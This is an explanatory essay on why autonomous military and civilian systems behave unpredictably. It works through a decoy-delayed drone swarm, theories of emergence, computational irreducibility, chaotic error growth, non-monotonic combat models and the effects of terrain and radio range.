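# Why the outcomes of autonomous systems can be unpredictable when they meet adversaries, terrain and other agents

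## Decisions, outcomes and what emergence means

An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects its own actions from what it senses, without a person approving each one. Armed forces have used such systems in narrow roles for decades, to manage flight controls, intercept incoming projectiles and identify targets. Driverless cars are the best-known civilian example. *Algorithmic fog of war*, an article on opaque AI models and the law of armed conflict, gives two main military reasons for extending their use. The first is speed, since a force that observes and acts faster than its opponent has an advantage. The second is that a machine that needs no operator can keep working where its radio link fails or an enemy jams it. But friendly forces seldom control or have mapped such places, so militaries most want autonomy in surroundings they know little about.

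Engineers can inspect an autonomous system's software, test its sensors and measure how often it meets its specification. The outcome in use also depends on opponents, terrain, weather, and nearby people and machines. Some outcomes arise only when all of these interact, so an engineer who examines the parts one at a time may miss them.

### Decisions and outcomes

An agent is anything in a scenario that senses and acts: a vehicle, a program, a person or an opponent's system. Its policy is the rule, written by engineers or learned from data, by which it turns what it senses into actions. If *s* stands for what an agent senses at some moment and *p* for its policy, then its decision is *p*(*s*). The outcome is what happens in the world after all the agents have acted:

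*Y* = *F*(*p*, *q*, *t*, *a*, *c*)

Here *Y* is the outcome, *p* the system's policy, *q* the policies of its opponents, *t* the terrain and other physical surroundings, *a* the other agents (allied units, civilians, passing aircraft) and *c* chance, such as a gust of wind or a lost radio message.

Nobody can write out *F* for a real engagement, but it is useful as a list of what an outcome depends on. Research on artificial agents supports that list. *Algorithmic fog of war* describes several ways in which environments differ, taken from Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook: whether the agent can observe everything relevant, whether the same action always leads to the same result, whether other agents are present, and whether the world changes while the agent is deliberating. Physical robots usually face the harder case in all four respects. On a battlefield they also meet allies, civilians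 and enemies at the same time.

A correct decision can have a bad outcome. For example, a driver brakes for a child in the road, and the car behind runs into hers. Even the system's own decisions depend on *s* as well as *p*, and *s* comes from the world. Two identical machines with identical software will therefore act differently if an opponent shows them different things. Designers may also make *p* itself partly random, so that an enemy who has studied the system cannot easily manipulate it. *Algorithmic fog of war* counts this randomness as another source of unpredictability.

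### A swarm crosses a valley

A swarm is a group of machines that coordinate by local rules and messages instead of individual human control. Suppose that twelve small rotor aircraft, flying side by side in a line, must cross a valley from one end to the other and photograph two missile launchers hidden somewhere in it. Each aircraft follows three rules:

1. Stay between 50 and 300 metres from the aircraft on either side.
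2. On detecting a heat source the size of a vehicle, circle it for three minutes and photograph it from all sides.
3. Turn for home when the battery falls to a fixed reserve.

The flight down the valley takes 25 minutes without stops, and the batteries allow 40 minutes before they reach the reserve. When one aircraft stops to circle, its neighbours have to hold back to keep their distance, and so do their neighbours, until the whole line is waiting. Two launchers at different points add six minutes, so the line reaches the far end after 31 minutes, with nine to spare.

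The opponent now sets out ten heated decoys, one for each of the first ten minutes of flight. The line repeatedly flies for a minute and then waits for three. By minute 40 it has finished with the tenth decoy and covered two fifths of the valley. Every battery is down to its reserve, so all twelve aircraft turn for home before anyone has seen the launchers, which stand in the last third of the valley.

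Every rule worked. The aircraft kept their spacing, photographed each heat source for three minutes, and never ran out of power. The decoys did not have to fool anyone for long, because even if analysts at home recognised all ten, the pictures would still not show the launchers. In Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), imagines a different case, in which a reconnaissance drone puts a target area in the wrong category because of spoofing or bad data. He is concerned about a single error cascading into unintended harm. A better classifier might prevent that error, but in the valley there is no wrong classification to correct.

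The number of decoys matters less than their placement. If the opponent sets the same ten side by side across the valley, changing only *q*, ten aircraft inspect them at once and the line loses three minutes instead of thirty. The line then photographs both launchers and reaches the far end after 34 minutes, so the mission succeeds instead of failing.

### What a component test holds fixed

Before the mission, engineers would have flown a single aircraft on a test range, with one warm target on the ground. It would have finished the route in 28 minutes and passed. Such a test differs from the mission in nearly every argument of *F*:

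| Argument | In the valley | On the test range |
|---|---|---|
| Own policy, *p* | three rules | the same three rules |
| Opponents, *q* | someone placing decoys | nobody |
| Terrain, *t* | a valley that nobody has surveyed | flat ground that the engineers know |
| Other agents, *a* | eleven more aircraft, local traffic | none |
| Chance, *c* | wind, worn batteries, lost messages | good weather, many repeated flights |

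(The eleven other aircraft count as other agents when the system under test is one aircraft. When it is the whole swarm, they belong to *p*.)

Repeating the range test a thousand times gives a very good estimate of how the aircraft performs at that one setting. The estimate applies to other settings only if there is reason to think that *F* changes little between them. There usually is such a reason for a rotor bearing, because its loads are much the same over the valley as over the range, but there is none for twelve aircraft facing an opponent. Flying all twelve on the range would help, because the engineers would see the line wait. However, they would also see it finish in good time unless someone on the range was trying to delay it.

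Makers of driverless cars have run into the same limit. Drawing on experience with vehicles already on the road, Koopman and Widen (2024) argue that industry safety standards focus on reducing the risk from specific, identified hazards and assume a human is supervising. Without a driver, the vehicle has to cope with an open world, where the possible situations can't all be listed in advance, enforce its own operating limits and obey the law. It also has to take part in what they call an ad hoc sociotechnical system of systems, a mixture of machines, people and services that nobody designed as a whole. In the terms used here, the human driver had been handling the unusual values of *t* and *a*, so the standards did not have to cover them.

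### Nominal, weak and strong emergence

Behaviour or properties are emergent when they arise from the interaction of parts that do not have them separately. Fromm's *Types and Forms of Emergence* gives the examples of a pile of sand, which has a slope although no single grain does, and a gas, which has a pressure although no single particle does. The average salary of a group of graduates is not emergent, because each graduate has a salary too. In the valley, the waiting of the whole line is emergent, because none of the three rules mentions a line and an aircraft flying alone has no neighbours to hold back.

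Philosophers distinguish kinds of emergence by how hard it is to derive the properties of a whole from its parts. A property is nominally emergent if the whole has it but a part could not. A clock tells the time, for example, which no single gear could do. Any clockmaker can still explain how the gears do it together. Under the philosopher Mark Bedau's formal definition, the behaviour of a whole is weakly emergent if it follows from the parts and the outside conditions but can be derived only by working through the interactions step by step. A strongly emergent property would be impossible to deduce, even for someone who knew everything about the parts and had unlimited computing power.

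Authors use the term "weak emergence" differently. Fromm reports that the philosopher David Chalmers calls behaviour weakly emergent when it is unexpected given the principles that govern the parts, and Fromm treats Bedau's meaning as the same. Bedau, however, uses the term for behaviour that can be derived only by simulation. An engineer who has watched a hundred simulations of a swarm no longer finds its behaviour unexpected but still has to run another simulation to derive it, so the behaviour is weakly emergent only in Bedau's sense. Bedau's sense is the one that matters for autonomous systems.

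Fromm classifies emergence by feedback. In his weak type, the state of the group acts back on its members. The halted line is a small example, since one aircraft's stop halts the line, which then holds back every other aircraft. Fromm considers such behaviour predictable in principle, though not in every detail. He places "multiple" emergence between weak and strong, for systems with many feedback loops, learning agents and a large influence from outside, and rates it chaotic or unpredictable. This type fits an engagement with an adaptive opponent better than the weak type does. However, Fromm's ratings are part of a scheme for sorting cases, and he does not derive them from measurements.

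The effect of ten decoys at one-minute intervals is simple enough to add up on paper. Addition no longer works if the decoys lie at irregular distances so that some inspections overlap, wind drains some batteries faster than others, and a few of the heat sources are moving trucks. Someone then has to run the flight from beginning to end to find the outcome. The swarm can be very hard to predict even though every step of its flight has an ordinary cause, so this doesn't require strong emergence, which Fromm considers rare.

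### Emergence and surprise

Some dictionaries make unpredictability part of the definition of emergence. Fromm quotes the *Oxford Companion to Philosophy*, which defines an emergent property as one that can be neither predicted from lower-level characteristics nor reduced to them. A clock's timekeeping would not qualify under that definition, but Fromm classes it as intentional emergence, in which designers adjust a machine until its parts together produce the function they want.

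Swarms are often of this kind. *Looking back and forward* (Cavalcante, Batista and Oquendo, 2024), a review of software engineering for groups of independently run systems, describes drones that belong to several city councils and gather to watch a flood zone. Each drone senses only its nearest neighbours and steers by its position relative to them. Together the drones form a flock that splits and rejoins as the work requires, and the mission depends on this behaviour. The review calls it an oxymoron, since the behaviour is expected by design but unexpected because it is emergent. The contradiction goes away if the behaviour is expected and unexpected to different people. Someone who studies a single drone would have trouble deducing the flock, but the engineers chose the steering rule because they knew that it produces flocks.

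Surprise can also occur without emergence. If a cracked solder joint brings down an aircraft, the crash surprises the owner even though the cause lies in one part. Fromm calls unforeseen hardware and software faults an undesirable form of emergence, which seems too broad by his own definition, because some of those faults are properties of a single component. Surprise depends on what an observer already knows. Whether emergence also depends on the observer is a separate dispute that matters mainly to people trying to measure emergence.

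Emergence can make a system more dependable. Daniel Trusilo, a researcher at the University of St. Gallen, suggests in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium* that the individual drones in a swarm may become less predictable while the swarm as a whole becomes more reliable, partly because an enemy finds it harder to defend against. He gives no trial data. The idea is plausible for the valley, where nobody can say in advance which aircraft will circle which object, and where losing one aircraft may not end the mission if its neighbours close the gap.

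### Technical and operational predictability

*Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) defines predictability as the degree to which one can say what an AI system will do. The definition covers correct outcomes as well as incorrect ones, so a swarm that finds both launchers by a route nobody foresaw has been unpredictable, even if its owners are satisfied with the result.

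*Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (Wallach, 2016) proposed a stricter definition of predictability to the states discussing autonomous weapons under a UN convention. Under this definition, a weapon is predictable if, within the limits of its task, it behaves as anticipated and that behaviour yields the intended result. The valley swarm does not qualify, because it behaves as anticipated but does not produce the intended result. Wallach added that an unanticipated event, force or resistance can alter even a highly predictable system.

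*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a UNIDIR study of military AI, distinguishes technical from operational predictability. Technical predictability is how consistently a system performs its function under stated conditions. Operational predictability is how far people can foresee its actions and their effects in a particular use. Suppose the aircraft completed the three-minute inspection correctly in 995 of 1,000 range flights, so its technical predictability is high. The evening before the mission, the commander asks how far the swarm will have got after 20 minutes. The answer is four fifths of the way if the valley is empty and one fifth if it contains the staggered decoys. The engineers do not know which it will be, and raising the number of correct inspections from 995 to 999 would not help them predict it.

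Changing the rules might make the swarm more predictable. If it could make only five stops along the whole line, it would reach the far end within 40 minutes whatever the opponent did with decoys, and its movements would be far easier to foresee. But it would also use all five stops on decoys and fly past the launchers, so greater operational predictability does not necessarily help the mission.

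High technical predictability holds only under the stated conditions. In *Known Unknowns*, a later UNIDIR report on data problems, Holland Michel (2021) warns that autonomous systems may not always perform in real use exactly as they did in development or testing. He calls the resulting failures "known unknowns" because people can be sure that some will occur but cannot say which.

Writers on military AI do not always distinguish technical from operational predictability. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a paper on large language models in military decision-making, describes the predictability problem as the difficulty of anticipating how a system will behave once deployed, even when it functions as designed. This description largely concerns operational predictability. But the paper's evidence includes models that invent facts or find patterns in noise, which are faults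 in the model and lower its technical predictability. The paper holds that thorough evaluation can reduce the problem. Testing the model alone may be enough to catch invented facts, but learning how a staff officer acts on its advice, and how an enemy then responds, would take trials with both.

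## Why knowing every part may not give the outcome

Fromm's *Ten Questions about Emergence* quotes the computer scientist Nick Jennings, who called the outcomes of interactions between software agents "inherently unpredictable". Forecasts of such outcomes can fail for three reasons. First, even someone who knows everything about a process may have no quicker way to learn what it does than to run it. Second, information about the conditions may be missing, and a small gap may grow into a large error. Third, another party may react to the forecast, as an ambusher does after learning which road a convoy will take. A faster computer helps with the first problem and a better sensor with the second, but neither helps much against an opponent who reacts.

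### Processes without a shortcut

*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) defines weakly emergent behaviour as behaviour that can be derived only by simulation. The simulation needs the rules that the system's parts follow and the system's external conditions, which include its starting state and, if the system is open, whatever enters it from outside while it runs. For the swarm in the valley, these conditions include the wind, the ground and every decoy, so an engineer who knows each aircraft perfectly has only part of what the simulation needs.

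Philosophers disagree about what "only by simulation" means. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports Jessica Wilson's objection that Bedau's definition describes a limit on what people know rather than a feature of the system. Suppose somebody finds a formula for how long any swarm takes to cross any valley. If "only by simulation" means that nobody has found another way, the crossing time was emergent until the formula was found. If it means that no other way exists, the crossing time was never emergent. An engineer without a formula must simulate in either case, but only the second meaning implies that no future analysis could replace the simulation.

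The physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed a reason why running a process might be the only way to learn its outcome. A process is computationally irreducible if no method can find its state after *n* steps with much less work than carrying out the *n* steps. His examples are cellular automata, rows of cells that are each black or white. All the cells update together at each step, and each cell's new colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. A rule assigns a new colour to each of the eight patterns that three cells can form, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

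Rule 254 turns a cell black if the cell or either neighbour is black. Starting from a single black cell, it produces 2*n* + 1 black cells after *n* steps, so we can calculate that there will be 2,000,001 after a million steps without running it. Rule 110 looks just as simple. It turns a cell white if all three cells are white, all three are black, or only the left neighbour is black, and turns it black otherwise. But there is no general formula for what it produces. *Prediction* (2010) describes rule 110 as a known case of irreducibility, and mathematicians have proved that, from a suitable starting row, it can carry out any computation that a computer can. This rules out a shortcut that answers every question about every starting row. Some questions are still easy, since a row that starts entirely white stays white.

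Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), report Wolfram's suggestion that people seem unable to model complex systems because some systems in nature are irreducible, meaning that no shortcut can predict their outcome. Some engineers include this lack of a shortcut in their definition of a complex system. Fass and Gechter, in *Towards a theory for Bio—Cyber Physical Systems Modelling* (2016), call a system complex if only experiments and simulations can predict its overall result, even for someone who knows all its components and rules. They call clockwork merely complicated, since time and talent are enough to understand it.

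A machine can have many interacting parts without belonging to the complex class. Fromm estimates in *On Engineering and Emergence* that only 2 to 5 per cent of the 256 rules are really complex, depending on how they are classified. The valley swarm has twelve interacting aircraft, but the delay caused by ten evenly spaced decoys could be calculated by addition alone.

### Coarse questions can be easier

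Israeli and Goldenfeld answered Wolfram by changing the question. People rarely want the colour of every cell, so the two physicists looked for rules that predict only large-scale features. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics*, as its title begins, a 2008 paper on the predictability of complex systems, sets out their test. The procedure has three steps:

1. Divide the row into blocks of equal length, and replace each block with a single cell by some fixed method that discards detail.
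2. Look for a new rule that acts on this shorter row.
3. Accept the new rule if two routes give the same answer: shortening the starting row and then applying the new rule, or running the original rule and then shortening the result.

Rule 254 has a simple coarse description. If the cells are grouped in pairs, and a pair counts as black when either of its cells is black, then two steps of rule 254 on the full row match one step of rule 254 on the row of pairs. Rule 110 is the more important case, and Israeli and Goldenfeld also found a coarse description of it that follows a much simpler, predictable rule. A process can therefore lack a general shortcut at the level of single cells but still have one for some of its large-scale features.

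*Prediction* estimates that the air in an office contains about 10²⁵ molecules and notes that the path of each becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. Predicting the air pressure does not require knowing those paths.

But the coarse rule can predict only the details it keeps. To predict whether the line will reach the far end of the valley, a planner needs to know how many inspections overlap and how long each lasts, but not which aircraft is circling. The coarse description leaves out that last detail, so the planner can't use it to predict which aircraft will be over a farmhouse in minute 12. Israeli and Goldenfeld add that the coarse description may have no shortcut of its own. They also studied rows of cells with no outside influences, whereas a swarm has to deal with weather and opponents. Their result shows that irreducibility in the details doesn't rule out prediction, but an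 engineer still has to find a coarse description that works for a particular swarm.

### Small errors that grow

A process can also defeat prediction when its rules are simple and a shortcut exists. Suppose a forecaster's estimate of the starting state is off by a small amount δ, and the error grows by the same proportion every minute. After *t* minutes the error is δe^(λ*t*). The growth rate λ is called the Lyapunov exponent, and a process with a positive λ is sensitive to its initial conditions. If Δ is the largest error that the user can accept, the forecast remains useful until

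*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

where *T* is the prediction horizon, the time at which the error reaches Δ, and ln is the natural logarithm.

If λ is 0.5 per minute, the starting position is known to within 1 metre and the acceptable error is 100 metres, the forecast horizon is 2 × ln 100, or 9.2 minutes. A sensor ten times as precise, accurate to 10 centimetres, extends the horizon by only 4.6 minutes, to 13.8, and another tenfold improvement adds the same again. Forecasting an hour ahead would require knowing the starting position to about a tenth of the width of an atom. Halving λ, however, doubles the original horizon to 18.4 minutes. Making a machine correct its deviations faster may therefore extend the horizon more than buying better instruments would.

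Vinyard's master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *Reducing non-monotonicities in combat models* (2001), illustrates this growth with the rule *x* → 4*x*(1 − *x*). Two runs that start about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart, one of them at 0.7, visibly separate between the 40th and 50th steps. For this rule λ is ln 2 per step, so the formula gives a horizon of 45 steps for an acceptable error of 0.01.

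The same rule also shows that sensitivity and irreducibility are different things. It has an exact solution,

*xₙ* = sin²(2ⁿθ), where sin²θ = *x*₀

so anyone can jump straight to step 1,000. The forecast still fails, because 2ⁿ multiplies the slightest error in θ. Rule 110 has the opposite difficulty, since a forecaster can know the starting row exactly and still have no general shortcut.

A forecast that fails at one time scale may work at another. In *On Engineering and Emergence*, Fromm notes that people can forecast tomorrow's weather well and the general character of a season roughly, but do badly in between. A short forecast can work because the error is still small, and a long one can work because it describes only the range through which the process moves, not where it will be at a given time.

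The formula assumes that λ is steady and that small errors grow smoothly. Machines that follow thresholds break this assumption. If an aircraft turns for home when its battery falls to 20 per cent, a reading of 20.1 keeps it on its route and a reading of 19.9 sends it back. The tiny difference becomes a large one in a single step, which λ cannot describe because it measures gradual growth.

### A stronger force that loses

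A study of combat models by the research organisation RAND centres on thresholds of this kind. Analysts use these models to compare weapons and plans, and usually expect them to be monotonic, meaning that adding troops to one side never makes its result worse. *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models* (Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa, 1991) showed that this expectation can fail in a simple model over wide ranges of its settings. It traced the reversals to commanders' calls for reinforcements, which depend on the state of the battle. This matters because, as the 1997 journal version explains, many modellers who would not trust a model to predict a battle still trust it for judging which of two forces is better.

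Vinyard's thesis gives the model in full. *B* and *R* are the numbers of Blue and Red troops in the fight, and at each step both sides lose troops in proportion to the enemy's numbers:

*B*ₙ₊₁ = *B*ₙ − *R*ₙ/2048

*R*ₙ₊₁ = *R*ₙ − *B*ₙ/512

One Blue soldier inflicts four times the losses of one Red soldier. Without reinforcements the two sides are evenly matched when Red has twice as many troops, and the ratio *R*/*B* then stays at 2. Above 2 it rises, and below 2 it falls. Each commander follows fixed rules:

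| | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Calls reinforcements if | *R*/*B* is 4 or more, or Blue is below 80% of its starting strength | *R*/*B* is 2.5 or less, or Red is below 80% of its starting strength |
| Withdraws if | *R*/*B* is 10 or more, or Blue is below 70% of its starting strength | *R*/*B* is 1.5 or less, or Red is below 70% of its starting strength |
| Reserves | five blocks of 300 | five blocks of 300 |
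| Delay after a call | 70 steps | 70 steps |

This model has no randomness, so anyone can follow a battle in a spreadsheet. Suppose Blue starts with 50 troops and Red with 120. The ratio of Red to Blue troops is 2.4, so Red calls for reinforcements at once. When they arrive at step 70, Red has 413 troops and Blue has 46. Blue now calls for reinforcements, which would arrive at step 140, but by step 95 the ratio has passed 10 and Blue withdraws, which counts as a loss.

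With ten more troops, Red starts at a ratio of 2.6, just above the level at which it would ask for help. The ratio rises as the fight goes on, so Red's commander calls nobody. Blue falls below 80 per cent of its starting strength at step 168 and calls for reinforcements. When they arrive at step 238, Blue has 336 troops against Red's 110. The ratio has dropped to about 0.3, so Red withdraws. Red loses because its extra troops kept the ratio too high for it to call for help early.

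Further increases reverse the result again:

| Red's starting strength (Blue has 50) | First call for reinforcements | End of the battle | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Red, at step 0 | Blue withdraws at step 111 | Red |
| 120 | Red, at step 0 | Blue withdraws at step 95 | Red |
| 130 | Blue, at step 168 | Red withdraws at step 238 | Blue |
| 170 | Blue, at step 125 | Blue withdraws at step 190 | Red |
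| 250 | Blue, at step 0 | Red withdraws at step 70 | Blue |
| 400 | Blue, at step 0 | Blue withdraws at step 54 | Red |

With 170 troops, Red wins because Blue gives up at step 190, five steps before its reinforcements would have arrived. With 250 troops, Red is large enough that Blue calls for reinforcements immediately, and they arrive in time.

The same pattern appears with larger forces. Vinyard found that when Blue has 450 troops, the winner changes back and forth many times as Red grows from 700 to 1,800. When Blue has 900, the winner changes only once, as a planner would expect. Blue wins until Red has about 2,800 troops, and Red wins from there on. An analyst who tried only the second case would have no reason to suspect that the winner could change repeatedly in the first.

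To find out how common the reversals are, Vinyard drew 144 maps showing which side wins. In each, he varied one pair of settings, such as the two starting strengths, over a wide range and fixed the other sixteen at sampled values. Reversals appeared in 78 maps. They appeared in every map that varied the reinforcement delays but in none that varied the withdrawal thresholds. That fits the short battles above, where the outcome for Red depends on who calls for help first and whether the help arrives in time.

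Those battles end within a few hundred steps, too early for small errors to grow much. Vinyard also ran a version without withdrawals, in which a battle can go on indefinitely, and compared ordinary 17-digit arithmetic with arithmetic of adjustable precision. After 3,278 steps, the force ratios in the 17-digit run and in more precise runs differed by more than 1, enough to trigger reinforcements in one case but not the other. Each extra digit of precision delayed such a disagreement by about 224 steps, which gives λ = ln 10/224, or about 0.01 per step, in the horizon formula. The RAND team ran its model for up to 200,000 steps, and Vinyard estimated that following a battle of that length exactly would take about 893 digits.

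Vinyard argues that the long runs may still give sound statistics, even though the computed battle is not the one the analyst specified. He relies on the shadowing lemma, a theorem about chaotic systems, by which a run with rounding errors stays close to some exact run that began from a slightly different state. He supports the claim by plotting 20,000 steps of the 17-digit run over a 90-digit run and finding that the points largely coincide. However, mathematicians have proved such lemmas only for certain classes of system, and a model with abrupt thresholds may not belong to them.

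### Is the reversal an artefact?

The RAND report set off several years of argument in *Phalanx*, the bulletin of the Military Operations Research Society, and Vinyard's thesis summarises it. One critic, Cooper, objected to how the commanders decide. In the battle with 130 Red troops, Red withdraws without using any of its five reserve blocks, which total 1,500 troops. Hardly any real commander would do that. Cooper changed the withdrawal rule to count reserves as well as troops in the fight, and the reversals disappeared in the case he examined. Huber and Tolk largely removed them by having each commander decide according to the mission instead of fixed thresholds.

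These results show that the reversals come from the decision rules, and that better rules can remove at least some of them. Reversals may still occur in real systems that use such rules. A fixed threshold is a poor model of an experienced general, but it may accurately describe a machine, because engineers often write thresholds into software. The swarm in the valley, for example, turns for home at a fixed battery level, even if the launchers are only one minute further on.

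Other critics blamed the absence of chance, arguing that real battles involve luck and that a model that includes it will smooth out sudden changes of winner. Louer, who had met the problem in a US Army model in 1971, recommended random decision thresholds and reported that they gave monotonic trends. Allen, Gillogly and Dewar replied with an example in which random thresholds made the reversals worse. Cooper pointed out that other limits in the model had kept those thresholds from taking effect, so the example did not properly test Louer's proposal.

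Lucas (1997), in *A Study of Non-Monotonicity and Randomness in Combat Models*, found that a model's result can depend substantially on where an analyst adds randomness and how much. Vinyard, whose thesis Lucas supervised, tested this by making different combinations of settings random, running each battle 1,000 times and mapping Red's probability of winning. Random attrition rates reduced his measure of reversals ten-thousandfold on average, but some other combinations increased it a hundredfold.

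The large reduction shows little about the effect of modest uncertainty, such as a scout miscounting an enemy column by a few per cent, because the noise Vinyard uses is far stronger. Vinyard gives the random attrition rates a standard deviation of one tenth of the square root of their mean. For Blue's losses, with a mean of 1/2048, the standard deviation is about four and a half times the mean. Noise that strong would blur almost any pattern, and unless the program discards negative draws, they would add troops to an army under fire.

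Randomness can remove narrow reversals that depend on exact numbers, but wide ones can survive it. In the small battles in the table, a Red force of 130 loses, but a miscount of ten troops is enough to change the result, so averaging over such errors smooths the reversal between 120 and 130. Averaging does much less to the difference between 100 and 250, because the larger force triggers a different sequence of decisions. Red still wins with 100 and loses with 250 when either side's starting strength changes by 5 per cent in either direction.

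Some larger models behave the same way. Vinyard reports that Saeger and colleagues found reversals in Vector-in-Command, a US Army combat model, that could not be traced to a programming error or bad data. They tried random variation but found no obvious way to tell in advance which variables to vary or by how much. These findings mean that an analyst cannot dismiss a reversal as a quirk without finding its cause. Both models are simplifications, though, so the findings do not prove that real battles contain such reversals.

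Whatever chance does to reversals, leaving it out of a combat model can bias the results. Lucas argued in *The stochastic versus deterministic argument for combat simulations* (2000) that replacing a random element with a fixed value almost always does so, and his examples include attrition, detection and tracking. A model without chance can therefore favour the wrong weapon even when its results look smooth.

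### Outcomes, distributions and bounds

Adding chance to a model changes what it predicts. A run without chance gives a single outcome, such as Red withdrawing at step 238. Repeated random runs give a distribution, which shows the possible outcomes and how probable each is. A forecast can also give a bound, which is a limit that no outcome will pass while stated conditions hold. These three kinds of forecast need different information, and one may be possible where another is not.

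Suppose Blue again has 50 troops and its scouts think Red has between 100 and 150. The scouts can't tell who will win, because Red wins with 120 troops and loses with 130. If they consider 100, 110, 120, 130, 140 and 150 equally likely, Red's chance of winning is one half, since it wins at the three lower strengths and loses at the three higher ones. This forecast is useful, but its accuracy depends on those probabilities being right. If Red always brings at least 130 troops to this sort of fight, its true chance of winning within the scouts' range is zero.

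Finding bounds on the outcome does not require weights. At 75 troops or fewer, Red faces a ratio of 1.5 or less and withdraws at once. At 500 or more, Blue withdraws at once. Vinyard observed the same thing on the full map of starting strengths, where the withdrawal thresholds enclose the region of reversals. Even if we cannot say who will win inside that region, we can be certain of the result outside it, as long as both commanders keep to their rules.

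People often summarize a distribution of outcomes by its average, which can hide what they most need to know. Armstrong's *A Stochastic Salvo Model for Naval Surface Combat* compares models with and without chance for warships that exchange missiles. The models tended to agree on the average number of ships that survive a salvo, but the paper found that this average can be highly misleading about the likely outcomes. For example, if a salvo sinks both of two ships half the time and misses both otherwise, one ship survives on average, although no single engagement ends with one survivor. An admiral who must avoid losing both ships needs to know the probability of that loss, which the average doesn't give.

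A planner who knew every decoy's position and every battery's state could try to simulate the swarm's exact flight in the valley. A planner who knew only how often past opponents had used decoys, and how they had arranged them, could estimate the chance of photographing both launchers, but that estimate would lose its value once an opponent changed tactics. The five-stop limit caps the delay from inspections however the decoys are arranged, although a strong headwind could still make the line late.

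## How terrain and surroundings shape outcomes

A machine that follows a few simple rules can leave a complicated track. In "The Psychology of Thinking", a chapter of *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Herbert Simon describes an ant crossing a beach to its nest. The ant climbs a steep dune at an angle, goes around a pebble and stops to exchange information with another ant. Its path is irregular and hard to describe, but Simon argues that the complexity is in the surface of the beach, not in the ant. Another small creature with its home in the same place might follow much the same path.

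Simon then imagines a machine of the ant's size with similar senses and a few rules, such as climbing steep slopes obliquely and going round obstacles it cannot cross. If these rules reproduce the ant's behaviour on that beach, the ant is simple as a behaving system, however complex its cells are. Simon treats this as a hypothesis to test.

The policy *p* is short and the terrain *t* is long. An engineer who knows every rule still needs a map of the beach to predict the path. With a good map, the engineer could work out the path by running the rules over it, so if the beach doesn't change, the difficulty is mostly missing information. Simon's ant hardly alters its surroundings, but when machines alter one another's, their paths become harder to predict.

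Terrain affects what an autonomous system can sense, where it can move, whom it can reach by radio and which situation it encounters next.

### Seeing and moving

Simon notes that the ant cannot see far ahead. It deals with obstacles as it reaches them, so it is easily trapped in a long detour.

A ground vehicle can get trapped in a gully even when every sensor reading is correct. Suppose the vehicle sees 30 metres ahead and steers towards its destination unless something blocks the way. On its route lies a gully 200 metres long, closed at the far end. The first 30 metres are open, so the vehicle drives in. When it reaches the wall at the end, it backs away until the wall is out of sensor range, then turns towards its destination and drives at the wall again. A record of where it has already been would get the vehicle out, but engineers who tested it on ground without gullies would have had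 no reason to add one.

Terrain can also make a task impossible above a certain speed. In *High-speed Flight in an Ergodic Forest*, Karaman and Frazzoli (2012) studied a bird or drone flying through an endless forest of randomly placed trees. They proved that above a critical speed, the bird will eventually hit a tree with probability one, whatever algorithm plans its flight and even if it knows the position of every tree. Below that speed, a path that never touches a tree exists with probability one.

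Their simplest case shows why speed matters. The bird flies forward at speed *ν* and can move sideways at a speed of up to 1 in either direction. The points it can reach lie in a cone with the opening angle

*α* = 2 arctan(1/*ν*)

The cone narrows from 90 degrees at *ν* = 1 to 23 degrees at *ν* = 5, so a faster bird has fewer gaps to choose from. Above the critical speed, no endless chain of gaps remains.

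A bird above the critical speed may still get through a small wood. At high enough speeds, its chance of survival falls exponentially with time, so if half the birds survive each 100 metres, about one in a thousand gets through a kilometre. Below the critical speed, the theorem guarantees that a clear path exists, but not that a drone seeing only nearby trees will find it. The sharp threshold depends on distant parts of the forest being roughly independent of each other, and Karaman and Frazzoli give a counterexample where they are not. For their numerical estimates, they assume that each tree's position is independent of the others, and they cite a finding that about 30 per cent of forest inventory plots in Finland fit this assumption. The result is mathematical and does not come from flight tests, but it implies that above the critical speed a drone has to slow down, because a better planner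 does not help.

### When a group loses contact

Aircraft in a group often pass messages along from neighbour to neighbour, so two of them can communicate even when they are far out of each other's radio range. Whether the whole group stays in contact depends on how many neighbours each aircraft has. For machines scattered at random over flat ground, *Naming Games in Two-Dimensional and Small-World-Connected Random Geometric Networks* (2011) gives the average as

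*k* = *ρ*π*r*²

where *ρ* is the number of machines per unit of area and *r* is the radio range. If *k* is low, the machines form many small groups. Above a critical value, one group contains a substantial share of all of them. Dall and Christensen (2008), in *Random Geometric Graphs*, simulated networks of up to four million points and put that value at 4.52 neighbours in two dimensions, close to the more precise estimate of 4.512 that they cite. The three-dimensional value is lower, at 2.74, but aircraft that all fly within a few hundred metres of the same height are spread over a sheet many kilometres wide, so the two-dimensional value is the relevant one.

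Suppose 100 aircraft are spread at random over a square of 10 km by 10 km. With a radio range of 1.5 km, each has 7.1 neighbours on average, well above the critical value. At 1.1 km the average is 3.8, and the group probably splits into disconnected parts. The critical value corresponds to a range of 1.2 km, a fifth less than the original. Hills, wet foliage, a lower flying height or an opponent's jammer could each shorten the range that much without any radio malfunctioning.

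The change is more gradual in a group this small. The smallest networks that Dall and Christensen simulated had 1,024 points, and the transition became less sharp as the networks got smaller, especially when points near the edges had no others beyond them. In our square, edges reduce the average number of neighbours at 1.5 km from 7.1 to about 6.1. A planner can say that the odds of keeping contact worsen quickly between 1.5 and 1.1 km, but not that the group will stay connected at 1.25 km and split at 1.15 km.

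Keeping every aircraft in contact is harder than keeping most of them in one large group. According to *Mobile Geometric Graphs, and Detection and Communication Problems in Mobile Wireless Networks* (2010), full contact requires an average of about ln *n* neighbours when the number of machines *n* is very large. For a million machines, that is 13.8 neighbours, compared with 4.5 for one large group. The formula is too crude for a hundred aircraft. At a range of 1.1 km, however, about two of the hundred would have no neighbour, not counting the extra losses near the edges.

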